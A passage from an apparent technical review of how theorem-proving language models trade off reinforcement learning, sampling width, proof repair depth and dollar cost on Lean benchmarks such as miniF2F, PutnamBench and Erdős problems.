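- Goedel-Prover, trained on example proofs without reinforcement learning, lost ten theorems on average over three repetitions.

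Burton concludes that reinforcement learning both gave V1.5 its ability to prove theorems and narrowed it. The comparison with the base model can't show this, because it skips the version of V1.5 trained only on example proofs. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports that this version solves 47.1% of miniF2F at pass@32, against 49.2% for the reinforcement-learning version. Most of the ability therefore came from the example proofs, and the narrowing may have too. Goedel-Prover's curve was also flat, with the same score at 16 and 32 attempts. Burton accepts that the schedule may simply have helped the model with the most room to improve, although Goedel-Prover had more room than V2-7B and did worse.

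A pass@32 of 49.2% is about 120 theorems, while Burton's ordinary run of the same model solved 42. Burton allowed only 1,024 tokens per attempt, which cuts off longer proofs. That limit is probably not the whole explanation, since He and colleagues found 512 tokens enough for over 99.5% of samples in their training runs. The schedule's best score is half of what plain sampling achieved elsewhere, so the schedule may have been making up for a weak setup. The lack of improvement from 32 to 64 attempts also comes from a single run. The gain at 16 attempts is better supported, since the average rose from 36.7 to 49.0 over three repetitions.

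### How training favours proofs that are already likely

The usual method of reinforcement learning for provers is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One update works like this:

1. The model writes a group of proofs of one theorem, typically 32.
2. Lean checks them. A correct proof gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 32 proofs are correct, each correct one scores about 2.6 and each incorrect one about −0.4.
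4. Training raises the probability of proofs with positive scores and lowers that of the others. A cap limits how much one update can gain from changing any proof's probability.

If the proofs in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. When the model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 72% of groups of 32 contain no correct proof. Most of the learning therefore comes from theorems the model can already prove fairly often.

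He and colleagues found a second imbalance, among the correct proofs of a single theorem. They ranked the proofs in each group by how likely the starting model was to write them, then checked which correct ones had become more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the top-ranked correct proofs and almost never that of the bottom-ranked ones, a pattern they call rank bias. GRPO's formula doesn't favour common proofs, since a 20% increase in probability counts the same for a rare proof as for a common one. They suspect the bias is a side effect of the optimiser.

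In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trace a similar collapse to sampling. Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs, A with probability 20% and B with 5%. A group of 32 samples contains A about 6.4 times and B about 1.6 times on average, so training reinforces A roughly four times as often. Probabilities must add up to 1, so A's growth comes partly at B's expense, and the next group contains even fewer copies of B. If B falls to 0.5%, it is missing from 85% of groups and has almost no chance of recovering. Lochab and colleagues confirmed each step in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability directly.

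This raises the theorem's own p, which is the total probability of all its correct proofs. But it lowers p on other theorems where A's style of proof fails and B's would have worked. Training of this kind can therefore raise p on easy theorems and lower it on hard ones.

He and colleagues started from DeepSeek's V1.5 model trained on example proofs, ran GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested on 200 others. GRPO clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16, but at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, the trained model did worse than the one it started from. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this loss, at least at moderate budgets. DeepSeek's V1.5-RL beats the same starting model at pass@128 on both miniF2F (51.2% versus 49.2%) and the held-out theorems (87.5% versus 83.1%).

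Learning from examples can also narrow the range of answers a model samples. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer competition problems without written reasoning. Between the first and fourth training epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%.

A model that scores lower with one attempt per problem can score higher with many. In a hypothetical example with two problems, model A always solves the first and never the second, while model B solves each with probability 10% per attempt. With one attempt per problem, A's expected score is 50% and B's is 10%. From seven attempts on, B is ahead, and its score approaches 100% while A's stays at 50% because extra attempts never solve the second problem.

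### Rewarding rare proofs

The *unlikeliness reward* of He and colleagues changes step 2 of GRPO. An incorrect proof still gets 0. A correct proof gets

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G,

where G is the group size and rank counts from 0 for the proof the model was most likely to write. In a group of 32, a correct proof at rank 0 earns 0.75 and one at rank 24 earns about 0.94. The rarer proof now gets the larger push.

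The effect appeared even during training, when each model wrote 32 proofs for each of 9,600 theorems. The unchanged starting model proved 7,707 theorems, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version with the unlikeliness reward 8,065. On the held-out theorems, the reward raised pass@N substantially at large N but lowered pass@1 and pass@2 slightly. The runs with the reward also used a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that change alone only stopped the decline at large N.

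He and colleagues then trained a model on a larger set of 11,000 theorems. It compares with its starting point as follows.

| Test set | Attempts | Starting model | With unlikeliness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out theorems | 32 | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| Held-out theorems | 128 | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| miniF2F | 32 | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| miniF2F | 128 | 49.2% | 50.6% |

The held-out theorems are fairly easy, because another prover had already solved almost all of them. The reward helped with the ones that the starting model rarely proved. On miniF2F the gain is three or four theorems, which is not far outside the error margins. There is no test on anything as hard as PutnamBench.

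Two later methods address the same problem, with results on ordinary-language mathematics. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to problems the model already solves most of the time, and recovers much of the pass@256 performance that GRPO loses. The method of Lochab and colleagues gives larger rewards to correct answers that are underrepresented among the correct ones. Its largest gain was 10 percentage points at pass@64 on the 2024 AIME, or about three of its 30 problems.

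### Training for pass@N directly

Ordinary training on examples maximises the probability p̂ that the model writes the given answer in one try. Chen and colleagues' Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO) instead maximises the probability that the answer turns up at least once in N tries, using the loss

−log(1 − (1 − p̂)^N).

This multiplies the ordinary update by the same weight that Ousherovitch and Tewari later used for single tactics, so an example has almost no effect on training once p̂ is well above 1/N (0.4% for N = 256). The weight mostly reduces training on easy examples. Chen and colleagues had found that, late in the first pass through the data, more training on the easiest problems lowered the model's pass@256.

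A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Mathlib proofs was given about 4,000 attempts per Lean theorem. Applying DCO to whole proofs raised its miniF2F score only from 37.4% to 38.7%. DCO was then applied to each tactic separately, with a setting, N_eff, that discourages the model from giving any tactic much more than a 1/N_eff chance. The model spreads its attempts over roughly N_eff tactics at each state, so a proof of L steps has a probability of about 1/N_eff^L. With 4,000 attempts, the model can reach proofs of about six steps when N_eff is 4. When N_eff is 16, it can reach only about three steps but tries more tactics at each one.

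No single setting raised the score by more than 2.1 points on miniF2F or 0.9 points on Mathlib. Pooling five models did far better, as the next table shows.

| | miniF2F | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 4,000 attempts | 37.4% | 55.6% |
| Ordinary model, 20,000 attempts | 39.5% | 57.0% |
| Five models with different settings, 4,000 attempts each | 43.6% | 62.2% |

Five times as many attempts added about two points or less for the ordinary model, so it was close to saturated. Splitting the same 20,000 attempts across five models proved ten more miniF2F theorems. The gains are similar on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues don't break them down by difficulty, but many of the new theorems must have had a very small p under the ordinary model.

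### Splitting a budget

*Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows why pooling attempts from different prompts works, using an example with two problems. Prompt 1 solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%, and Prompt 2 has the reverse rates. Ten attempts with Prompt 1 solve the first problem with probability 65.1% and the second with probability 9.6%, an average of 37.3%. With five attempts per prompt, each problem is solved with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.99⁵, or 43.8%. The advantage of splitting the attempts is tiny at first and grows with the budget.

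| Attempts per problem | All with one prompt | Half with each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 99.7% |

With 100 attempts, the single prompt almost certainly solves the problem that suits it, and most of the attempts after the first success are wasted. Its p on the other problem is still 1%. Splitting the attempts between two prompts barely lowers the chance of solving the easy problem and raises the average p on the hard one from 1% to 5.5%. Splitting helps on problems that are hard for one prompt and easier for another.

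Splitting attempts between prompts hurts when one prompt is better on every problem. If Prompt 1 had a 10% chance on both problems and Prompt 2 had 1%, ten attempts with Prompt 1 would solve 65.1% of problems on average, while an even split would solve 43.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that on competitive programming problems, eight attempts divided evenly among different models, temperatures and programming languages beat 512 attempts with the best single combination. On a mixed benchmark of reasoning, language and data tasks, an even split did no better than the best single combination, and they gained only after learning the proportions from training problems.

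A single model can in principle cover both styles. If the model in the example picked a style at random for each attempt, it would solve 43.2% of the problems with ten attempts, nearly as many as the even split. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) prove in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* that the even split always beats such a random mixture when the two success rates differ. More importantly, they found that trained models don't mix evenly. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by depth-first and breadth-first search. On many puzzles, the trained model used the same method in nearly every attempt, even when the training data contained equal amounts of both.

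One remedy, mode-conditioning, labels each training example with its method, or trains a separate model for each method, and then divides the attempts equally at test time. With 1,024 attempts, this improved results by as much as 8 points on ordinary puzzles and 20 on a set where only one of the two methods had a realistic chance. On competition mathematics, with worked solutions from two models as the two styles, 256 attempts matched 1,024 from a model with ordinary training. The gains were largest on problems that were hard for one method. Nobody has reported a test on Lean proofs.

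Something similar may be possible without retraining. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) took small models whose pass@k had fallen during training on worked solutions and started each attempt with a random choice from the eight most likely first tokens. This recovered much of the loss and worked better than raising the temperature, particularly for budgets of 8 to 32 attempts. The models could still produce the alternative approaches but had become unlikely to start on them. Burton's openings rely on the same idea, though Nguyen and colleagues tested their method only on grade-school word problems, so the evidence for it, too, is mainly from easy problems.

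*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) is the most direct test of mixing models in Lean. It used theorems from seven real Lean projects, where proofs depend on definitions and lemmas local to the project. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, was better at using that context, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist, was better at writing valid Lean. Splitting the attempts between them solved more theorems than using either model alone with the same number of calls.

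The mixture also stopped gaining after about 16 calls on theorems from the Carleson project, a formalisation of a result in Fourier analysis. It had proved 50% of them, compared with 46% for the specialist and 40% for the general model at 32 calls. The percentages fit a set of 50 theorems, so the lead over the specialist would be two theorems. Liu and colleagues don't separate easy theorems from hard ones. The method that kept improving at larger budgets also repaired failed proofs.

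Mixing models can add only theorems that one model proves and another misses, and an easy benchmark may have very few of these. In the earlier comparison of four provers on miniF2F, pooling all four would have proved only three more theorems than the best prover alone.

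## Many short attempts or fewer long ones

A prover with a fixed budget can start more fresh attempts (width) or work longer on each one (depth). With 256 model calls, it can write 256 separate proofs, or write 16 proofs and revise each up to 15 times using Lean's error messages. Revising can keep the parts of a failed proof that were right, which a fresh attempt throws away, but it may also keep a bad idea.

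One long attempt is better than several short ones when it is more likely to find a proof than they are together. If an attempt of R calls succeeds with probability s, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 2s − s². A single attempt of 2R calls has to exceed that, so doubling the length must raise the success rate from 1% to more than 1.99%, or from 50% to more than 75%.

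### Repairing a proof with Lean's error messages

In each repair round, OProver gives its model the theorem, the latest failed proof, Lean's error messages and a few verified proofs of similar theorems. It leaves out earlier failed proofs, so the input stays short however many rounds it runs.

*OProver* also compares ways to split a fixed number of calls between attempts and rounds. On miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench and MathOlympiadBench, 16 rounds per attempt worked best at all but the smallest budgets. Scores were still rising at 16 rounds, so the best number may be higher. On PutnamBench, eight rounds worked best. With 256 calls, 32 attempts of eight rounds solved 11.3% of the problems, and 16 attempts of 16 rounds solved 10.7%. That gap is only about four problems, but eight rounds also scored highest at every budget from 16 calls up, for both model sizes.

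The paper explains the result by noting that single attempts rarely succeed on PutnamBench, so the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is very sensitive to the number of attempts k. When p, the success rate of a single attempt, is small, the chance is just as sensitive to p. Halving k does no harm if the extra rounds double p, so the result implies that they didn't. A likely reason is that more first drafts on Putnam problems than on easier ones start from an idea that can't work. Error messages help to fix the Lean, but they rarely supply a new idea.

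Repair can still greatly reduce the number of proofs needed for a hard problem. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that solved problem 2 from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad with 8 to 16 attempts, each refined 8 to 16 times, or 64 to 256 proofs in total. Without refinement, it needed 8,192 attempts. If 8,192 attempts give an even chance of success, p is about 0.0085%, and 256 attempts without refinement would succeed only about 2% of the time.

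The saving of 32 to 128 times comes from a single problem, so it isn't a typical figure. Seed-Prover's model summarises its progress between rounds, and its revisions sometimes changed the whole line of reasoning as well as fixing errors. A prover that can change its approach during repair gets some of the benefit of a fresh attempt without starting a new one.

### Longer reasoning before the proof

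Depth can also mean letting the model reason at length before it writes any Lean. In *EconProver*'s measurements, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generates an average of 443 tokens for a direct proof attempt and 4,488 for one with long reasoning.

| Attempts on each miniF2F theorem | Tokens per theorem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with long reasoning | 4,500 | 58.6% |
| 8 direct | 3,500 | 63.1% |
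| 16 direct | 7,100 | 65.6% |
| 32 direct | 14,200 | 68.0% |
| 8,192 direct | 3.6 million | about 75% |
| 32 with long reasoning | 144,000 | 75.8% |

Short, direct attempts solve more problems than long ones at small token budgets, but long attempts solve more at large budgets. Eight direct attempts solve more problems than one long attempt and use fewer tokens, while 32 long attempts solve as many as 8,192 direct ones with about 4% of the tokens.

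This is because the two kinds of attempt suit different theorems. As described earlier, long reasoning helps mainly on the contest problems. Of the theorems below olympiad level that the model can prove at all, about 83% need no long reasoning. A few direct attempts prove those with little compute, and each direct attempt at the remaining theorems has a very small chance of success.

Gains from direct sampling shrink quickly as attempts increase. In one of the paper's tests, going from 8 to 32 attempts added 6.1 percentage points, while going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6. In another, on miniF2F's test half, going from 8 to 32 added 4.9 points and going from 64 to 128 added 1.1. These results can't come from the same run, because pass@k never falls as k grows, so going from 64 to 128 can't add more than going from 32 to 128. Gains shrink in both tests, but the exact size of the slowdown is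 unclear.

*EconProver* attributes the slowdown to attempts that repeat one another. The researchers counted the distinct three-token runs in the first 20 tokens of each proof as samples accumulated. This count rose and flattened along with the success rate, but that is weak evidence because both curves have to do so as the number of samples grows. Repeated attempts also don't lower the next attempt's chance of success, as the previous section explained.

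More reasoning can save money when a stronger model works on harder problems. Moalla and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 PutnamBench problems in h1, their simple proving loop. At low reasoning effort, it solved 89 problems at an average of $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at an average of $5.34 each, because it needed far fewer rounds of trial and error.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

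Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, split an attempt into two parts. The prover first has to discover a strategy that can work, and then it has to execute it, which means turning it into a complete proof. They divide the budget into equal blocks of computation. If p(k) is the probability of first finding a strategy in block k, and ε(l) is the probability of finishing the proof within l blocks of finding it, the probability of success within K blocks is

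s(K) = p(1) × ε(K) + p(2) × ε(K − 1) + … + p(K) × ε(1).

A strategy found in the first block has all K blocks left for execution, and one found in the last block has only one.

The best way to split a budget depends on ε. The table applies the formula to eight blocks, using invented numbers. In the first three rows, an attempt without a strategy has a 10% chance of finding one in each block. "Slow" execution finishes 20% of proofs within one block of finding the strategy, 60% within two, 90% within three and all within four.

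| Situation | 8 attempts of 1 block | 4 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution always takes one block | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Half of the strategies finish in one block, the rest never do | 33.7% | 32.9% | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| Slow execution | 14.9% | 27.7% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Slow execution, strategy found only in the first block (10% chance) | 14.9% | 21.9% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
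| Slow execution, strategy found only in the first block (60% chance) | 64.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |

If execution is immediate, the split makes no difference, because every block is another chance of discovery. If some strategies cannot lead to a proof, short attempts are better, since a long attempt can get stuck on one of them. If execution is slow but always succeeds eventually, one long attempt is best. Hasan and colleagues prove that this last result holds in general when discovery is rare and equally likely in every block.

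The last two rows assume that a prover settles on an idea in its first draft and then only repairs it, instead of continuing to look for strategies. Moderate depth is then best, and the best depth is greater when good ideas are easier to find. OProver's results show the same pattern, with 16 rounds best on the easier benchmarks and eight on PutnamBench. This doesn't prove that OProver works this way, but it shows how a small chance of success can favour width.

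Hasan and colleagues tested the formula on 57 olympiad problems with four general-purpose models, running each setting three times, for 171 attempts per model. One block was 200,000 output tokens. To measure execution separately, they gave the model a correct strategy of at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to finish the proof.

Given the strategy, GPT-5.5 finished 162 of the 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so extra time barely improved execution. Claude Opus 4.8 improved more, from 113 to 153. A forecast for Opus that treated every block as a fresh chance was off by about 7 solved attempts on average, while one that included execution was off by about 3. The first forecast was accurate for GPT-5.5.

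GPT-5.6 Sol graded these proofs, which were written in ordinary language. A panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50 proofs. Nobody has made the same measurements in Lean, where execution also includes writing valid code and finding the right library lemmas. On CAM-Bench, models' ordinary-language proofs passed far more often than their Lean proofs. Execution is therefore probably slower in Lean, which should favour longer attempts, provided the prover can still change its strategy during an attempt.

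### Attempts that run for hours

Provers built on strong general-purpose models can keep one attempt going almost indefinitely. In h1, the model edits a Lean file, and Lean checks every edit. When the model submits the file or reaches its turn limit, a separate program tests the proof. If the proof fails, another model call summarizes the attempt, and the prover continues from the same file with that summary. The attempt ends only when the program accepts a proof or the money runs out. Among successful attempts, the largest number of summaries was 1,123 and the longest running time was 95 hours.

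A longer attempt helps only if the prover does useful work in the extra time. Moalla and colleagues found three things that affect this:

- **Clearing the context.** On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when the loop summarised after every turn, 72 with a summary every ten turns and 60 with one every 200. Frequent summaries lose useful detail, but a very long history makes the model less effective.
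- **Persistence.** On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, although each attempt had the same $150 limit. The detailed instructions included a direction not to give up because a problem is open.
- **Acting on failure.** Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, submitted the same unchanged file 170 times on one algebra problem. On the same problem, h1 changed the file after each of 17 failures and then succeeded.

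The six Erdős problems are taken or adapted from a large catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. They were open until Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran this system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it proved nine.

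AlphaProof Nexus has a basic agent, which is a loop much like h1 whose attempts share nothing, and a full agent, which runs ten provers at once. These provers add partial proofs to a common pool, a cheaper model ranks them, and the provers continue from promising ones. They can also pass individual goals to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover that uses tree search.

After the full agent had solved the nine problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent 100 times on each, and it also solved all nine. Of the six problems they report in detail, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on Erdős 125 and 138, and about twice as expensive on the other four. These comparisons probably favour the full agent, because they include only problems it had already solved and leave out any that only the basic agent could have solved.

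Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on the same six problems with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, making 16 attempts at each. The table shows the average chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. For the full agent, one attempt means one run of all ten provers.

| Attempts in the group | h1 | AlphaProof Nexus, basic | AlphaProof Nexus, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 63.4% | – |
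| 6 | 82.9% | 76.1% | – |
| 10 | 83.3% | 81.8% | – |

One h1 attempt did better than three attempts by the basic agent, but with ten attempts each, the two did about equally well. h1 could not have scored above 83.3% here because it failed to solve Erdős 125 in all 16 of its attempts.

On the other five problems, one h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including the cost of failures. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping them all at the first proof cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate. With a larger budget, running all three attempts to their full length succeeds about 96% of the time, a rate that a single attempt never reaches. The best split also varies by problem. On Erdős 152, groups of ten attempts were the best choice at around $480 and groups of six at around $535.

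These results are averages over five problems, with 16 attempts each, so the dollar figures are rough. They are also weak evidence about a typical open problem, because another system had already shown that these five can be solved. h1 settled eight of 236 other targets that were listed as open.

Erdős 125 is the question of whether the sums of a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and a number that uses only those digits in base 4 have positive lower density, which means roughly that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers. All 16 h1 attempts ended because Lean ran out of time, so they show a weakness in the software more than a limit on the model's mathematics. The full agent solved the problem in half of its runs, while groups of ten basic attempts succeeded only 10% of the time. That fits a success rate of about 1% per basic attempt, and at that rate 16 attempts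 would all fail 85% of the time anyway.

Sometimes neither more attempts nor longer ones are enough. Using Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed in all 11 attempts at a group theory theorem from FormalQualBench, spending about $6,000 and 255 hours. MerLean-Prover, which splits a theorem into lemmas, proved it with the same model in just over three hours. h1 also found a proof when Moalla and colleagues switched it to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

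### Comparing cost instead of attempts

Systems with the same k can do very different amounts of work. At pass@1 on PutnamBench, Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas, can revise its plan up to 16 times, while the minimal agent of Requena and colleagues can run for up to 50 iterations.

A setup with more attempts can even have a smaller total budget. In Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, solved 54.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems at pass@32 in a simple setup with access to Lean. In h1, the same model solved 89.0% of all 672 problems at pass@1, for about $1.08 per problem. Comparing k alone would suggest that the setup with 32 attempts had the larger budget, but the two scores don't show whether it did.

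Moalla and colleagues therefore argue for comparing cost. For any spending limit, they count the problems with an accepted proof within the limit, and average the spending over all problems, including failures. To separate the effect of the proving method from that of the model, they compare methods using the same model wherever they can.

Token counts are a less reliable measure of cost for this kind of prover than for the short attempts that *EconProver* studied. A generated token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has stored from an earlier call, and an agent that keeps rereading a long history uses a lot of this cheaper input. Generated tokens made up 34% of h1's cost on one set of PutnamBench problems and 89% of the cost of the minimal agent, which rewrites the whole proof each time.

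Dollars are an imperfect unit too, because a cost comparison between two models partly reflects the prices that companies set. Moalla and colleagues would prefer to count computer operations, but companies rarely publish those figures. Published costs also differ in what they include. Some cover every problem and others only the solved ones, and the costs that Tsoukalas and colleagues give for their full agent leave out AlphaProof, which adds about $60 per problem.

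Whether failures count can matter a lot. In an example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof after spending $1, a 10% chance of finding one after spending $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. The table compares one attempt with two parallel attempts that both stop as soon as either finds a proof.

| | Chance of success | Average cost when it succeeds | Average cost including failures |
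|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | $12 | $20.80 |
| Two parallel attempts | 99% | $8 | $9.92 |

When some attempts succeed quickly and others drag on, running two in parallel uses less compute and succeeds more often than one long attempt, because the search can stop as soon as either succeeds. A single long attempt is better when progress is steady and a restart would lose it.

Some evaluations now set a spending limit and leave the number of attempts to the agent. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests agents on conjectures about integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture on the full set, $200 on a smaller set, and 72 hours of working time. Each agent has a tool that shows its remaining budget, so it can decide whether to continue or try something else.

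### Spending more only where cheap attempts failed

A prover doesn't have to give every theorem the same budget. The simplest adaptive rule is to stop working on a theorem once it is proved. Reset and Discard, the method of Meir and colleagues, also moves on to another problem after every failure, so no single hard problem uses up the budget.

To illustrate the effect, suppose there are 100 theorems with the widely spread success rates from the earlier example, which average 10%, and enough money for 1,000 independent attempts.

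| Rule | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Make 10 attempts at every theorem | about 45 |
| Go round the unsolved theorems, one attempt at a time | about 53 |
| Stay with each theorem for up to 100 attempts before starting the next | about 23 |

Repeatedly trying one theorem works poorly because each failure is evidence that the theorem is hard. After 50 failures, the average chance of success on the next attempt is 0.9%, compared with 10% on an untried theorem. Using the rule doesn't require knowing any theorem's difficulty in advance. It is less useful for someone who wants a proof of one particular theorem, and it assumes that leaving a failed attempt loses no progress, which isn't true for an agent halfway through a long proof.

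A system can also match the kind of attempt to the theorem. *EconProver* trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to decide when to reason at length. It ran the model on training problems to find which ones the model could solve directly, then taught the model to prefer a direct proof on those and long reasoning on the rest. The table shows the trained model's results on miniF2F with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Method | Attempts with long reasoning | Average tokens per attempt | Solved |
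|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason at length | 0% | 443 | 68.0% |
| Let the prompt decide, without training | 18.1% | 1,433 | 71.7% |
| Train the model to decide | 14.8% | 1,186 | 75.4% |
| Always reason at length | 100% | 4,488 | 75.8% |

The trained model solved one theorem fewer than the model that always reasons at length, and it used 26% of the tokens. The paper reports a reduction to 15%, which is close to the share of attempts with long reasoning. The researchers then trained eight versions of a short prefix, each on problems of a different difficulty, and divided the attempts equally among them. Without long reasoning, this raised pass@16 from 65.6% to 70.5%. For a second model, Goedel-Prover-V2, the two methods together reduced computation to about 12% of the original, and the score fell from 84.4% to 84.0%.

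Seed-Prover has three settings for theorems of increasing difficulty. The light setting solved the 2022 olympiad problem in one to two hours. The medium setting adds a separate round of repair for each difficult lemma. The heavy setting starts by proposing about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and uses the best results to try to prove the theorem. It can run for days, and Seed-Prover needed it for two of the problems it solved from the 2025 olympiad.

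Adaptive spending makes the last few problems very expensive. The first PutnamBench run of h1 with GPT-5.5 cost an average of $9.17 per problem and left two problems unsolved. Eight more attempts at each solved both, but they cost about $5,800 in total, which nearly doubled the average to $17.86. Seven of the eight attempts at one of them succeeded after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected its statement, so the earlier failure may have had little to do with the budget.

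A finer rule decides during an attempt whether to continue or start again. Hasan and colleagues used their model of discovery and execution to make this decision after each block. The rule compares the estimated chance that one more block will finish the current attempt with the chance that a new attempt will succeed in one block. They measured how many successes each policy lost, out of 171 attempts, relative to the better choice on each problem.

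| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Use the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

The rule was best for three of the four models, but the gains were about one success in 171 attempts. The right fixed policy for each model would have done nearly as well, with an average loss of 1.79. The difference was largest for Muse Spark, which gained very little from continuing. Moalla and colleagues also mention a learned controller for Lean provers, built by Rögnvaldsson and others, that cuts the computation spent on failed attempts, but they prefer to let the model choose whether to continue or start again, since the best balance varies with the budget and the problem.

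### Agents that share their work

Many large systems now run provers that exchange results, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't apply to them. Seed-Prover's heavy setting pools proved lemmas from every line of work, and the full AlphaProof Nexus agent shares partial proofs among its ten provers. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. That was one run of a very large system, so it shouldn't be called pass@10,000.

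Sharing can make a group of agents much stronger than the same number of separate attempts. If a proof needs ten lemmas and each agent can prove only one or two, no agent will finish alone, but together they may prove all ten. Sharing can also make the group weaker if a wrong idea spreads to every agent. The Erdős problems provide evidence of both. On problem 125, ten cooperating provers succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 10% for groups of ten separate provers. On the other five problems, the cooperating provers succeeded 76% of the time and the separate groups about 96%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the cooperating provers also had AlphaProof and the two systems may have spent different amounts.

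Estimating the success rate of a cooperating system requires running the whole system several times on the same problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full agent ten times per problem. Repeating a run at the scale of the Navier–Stokes one would be extremely expensive, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate above a few percent.

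## Whether pass@k measures ability or search

Pass@k rises both when a model improves and when it gets more attempts, so a high pass@8192 could come from a good model or from checking many attempts. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. Most of their experiments use mathematics written in ordinary language, but the arguments also apply to Lean.

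### Pass@k as the limit of a model's ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can solve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 olympiad-level problems that were not in its training set, and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems.

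| Training steps | Olympiad problems, pass@1 | Olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 on the olympiad problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. In other model families, and in models for coding and for problems with pictures, the trained models also scored higher at small k but fell behind the base models at tens or hundreds of attempts. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

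Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient but not more able. They don't regard the base model's ability as a fixed limit, because a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions scored higher than its base model at every k.

The table gives stronger evidence that ability didn't grow than that it shrank. After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points on the olympiad problems and had risen by 1.0 on MATH500. Most of the loss came later, when pass@1 had almost stopped improving. The Lean results described earlier are also mixed. The curves crossed in He and colleagues' training run, but DeepSeek's prover was still ahead at pass@128.

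### Where the training effort goes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the loss to problems the model can already solve. Training usually samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate p per attempt is probably around 10%, and pass@256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives, which lowers its success on other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

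They also found problems that the base model failed 256 times and the trained model solved, although the reverse was more common. Some of these differences would have appeared without any training, because a model that solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing all 256. The experiment with restricted training is therefore better evidence.

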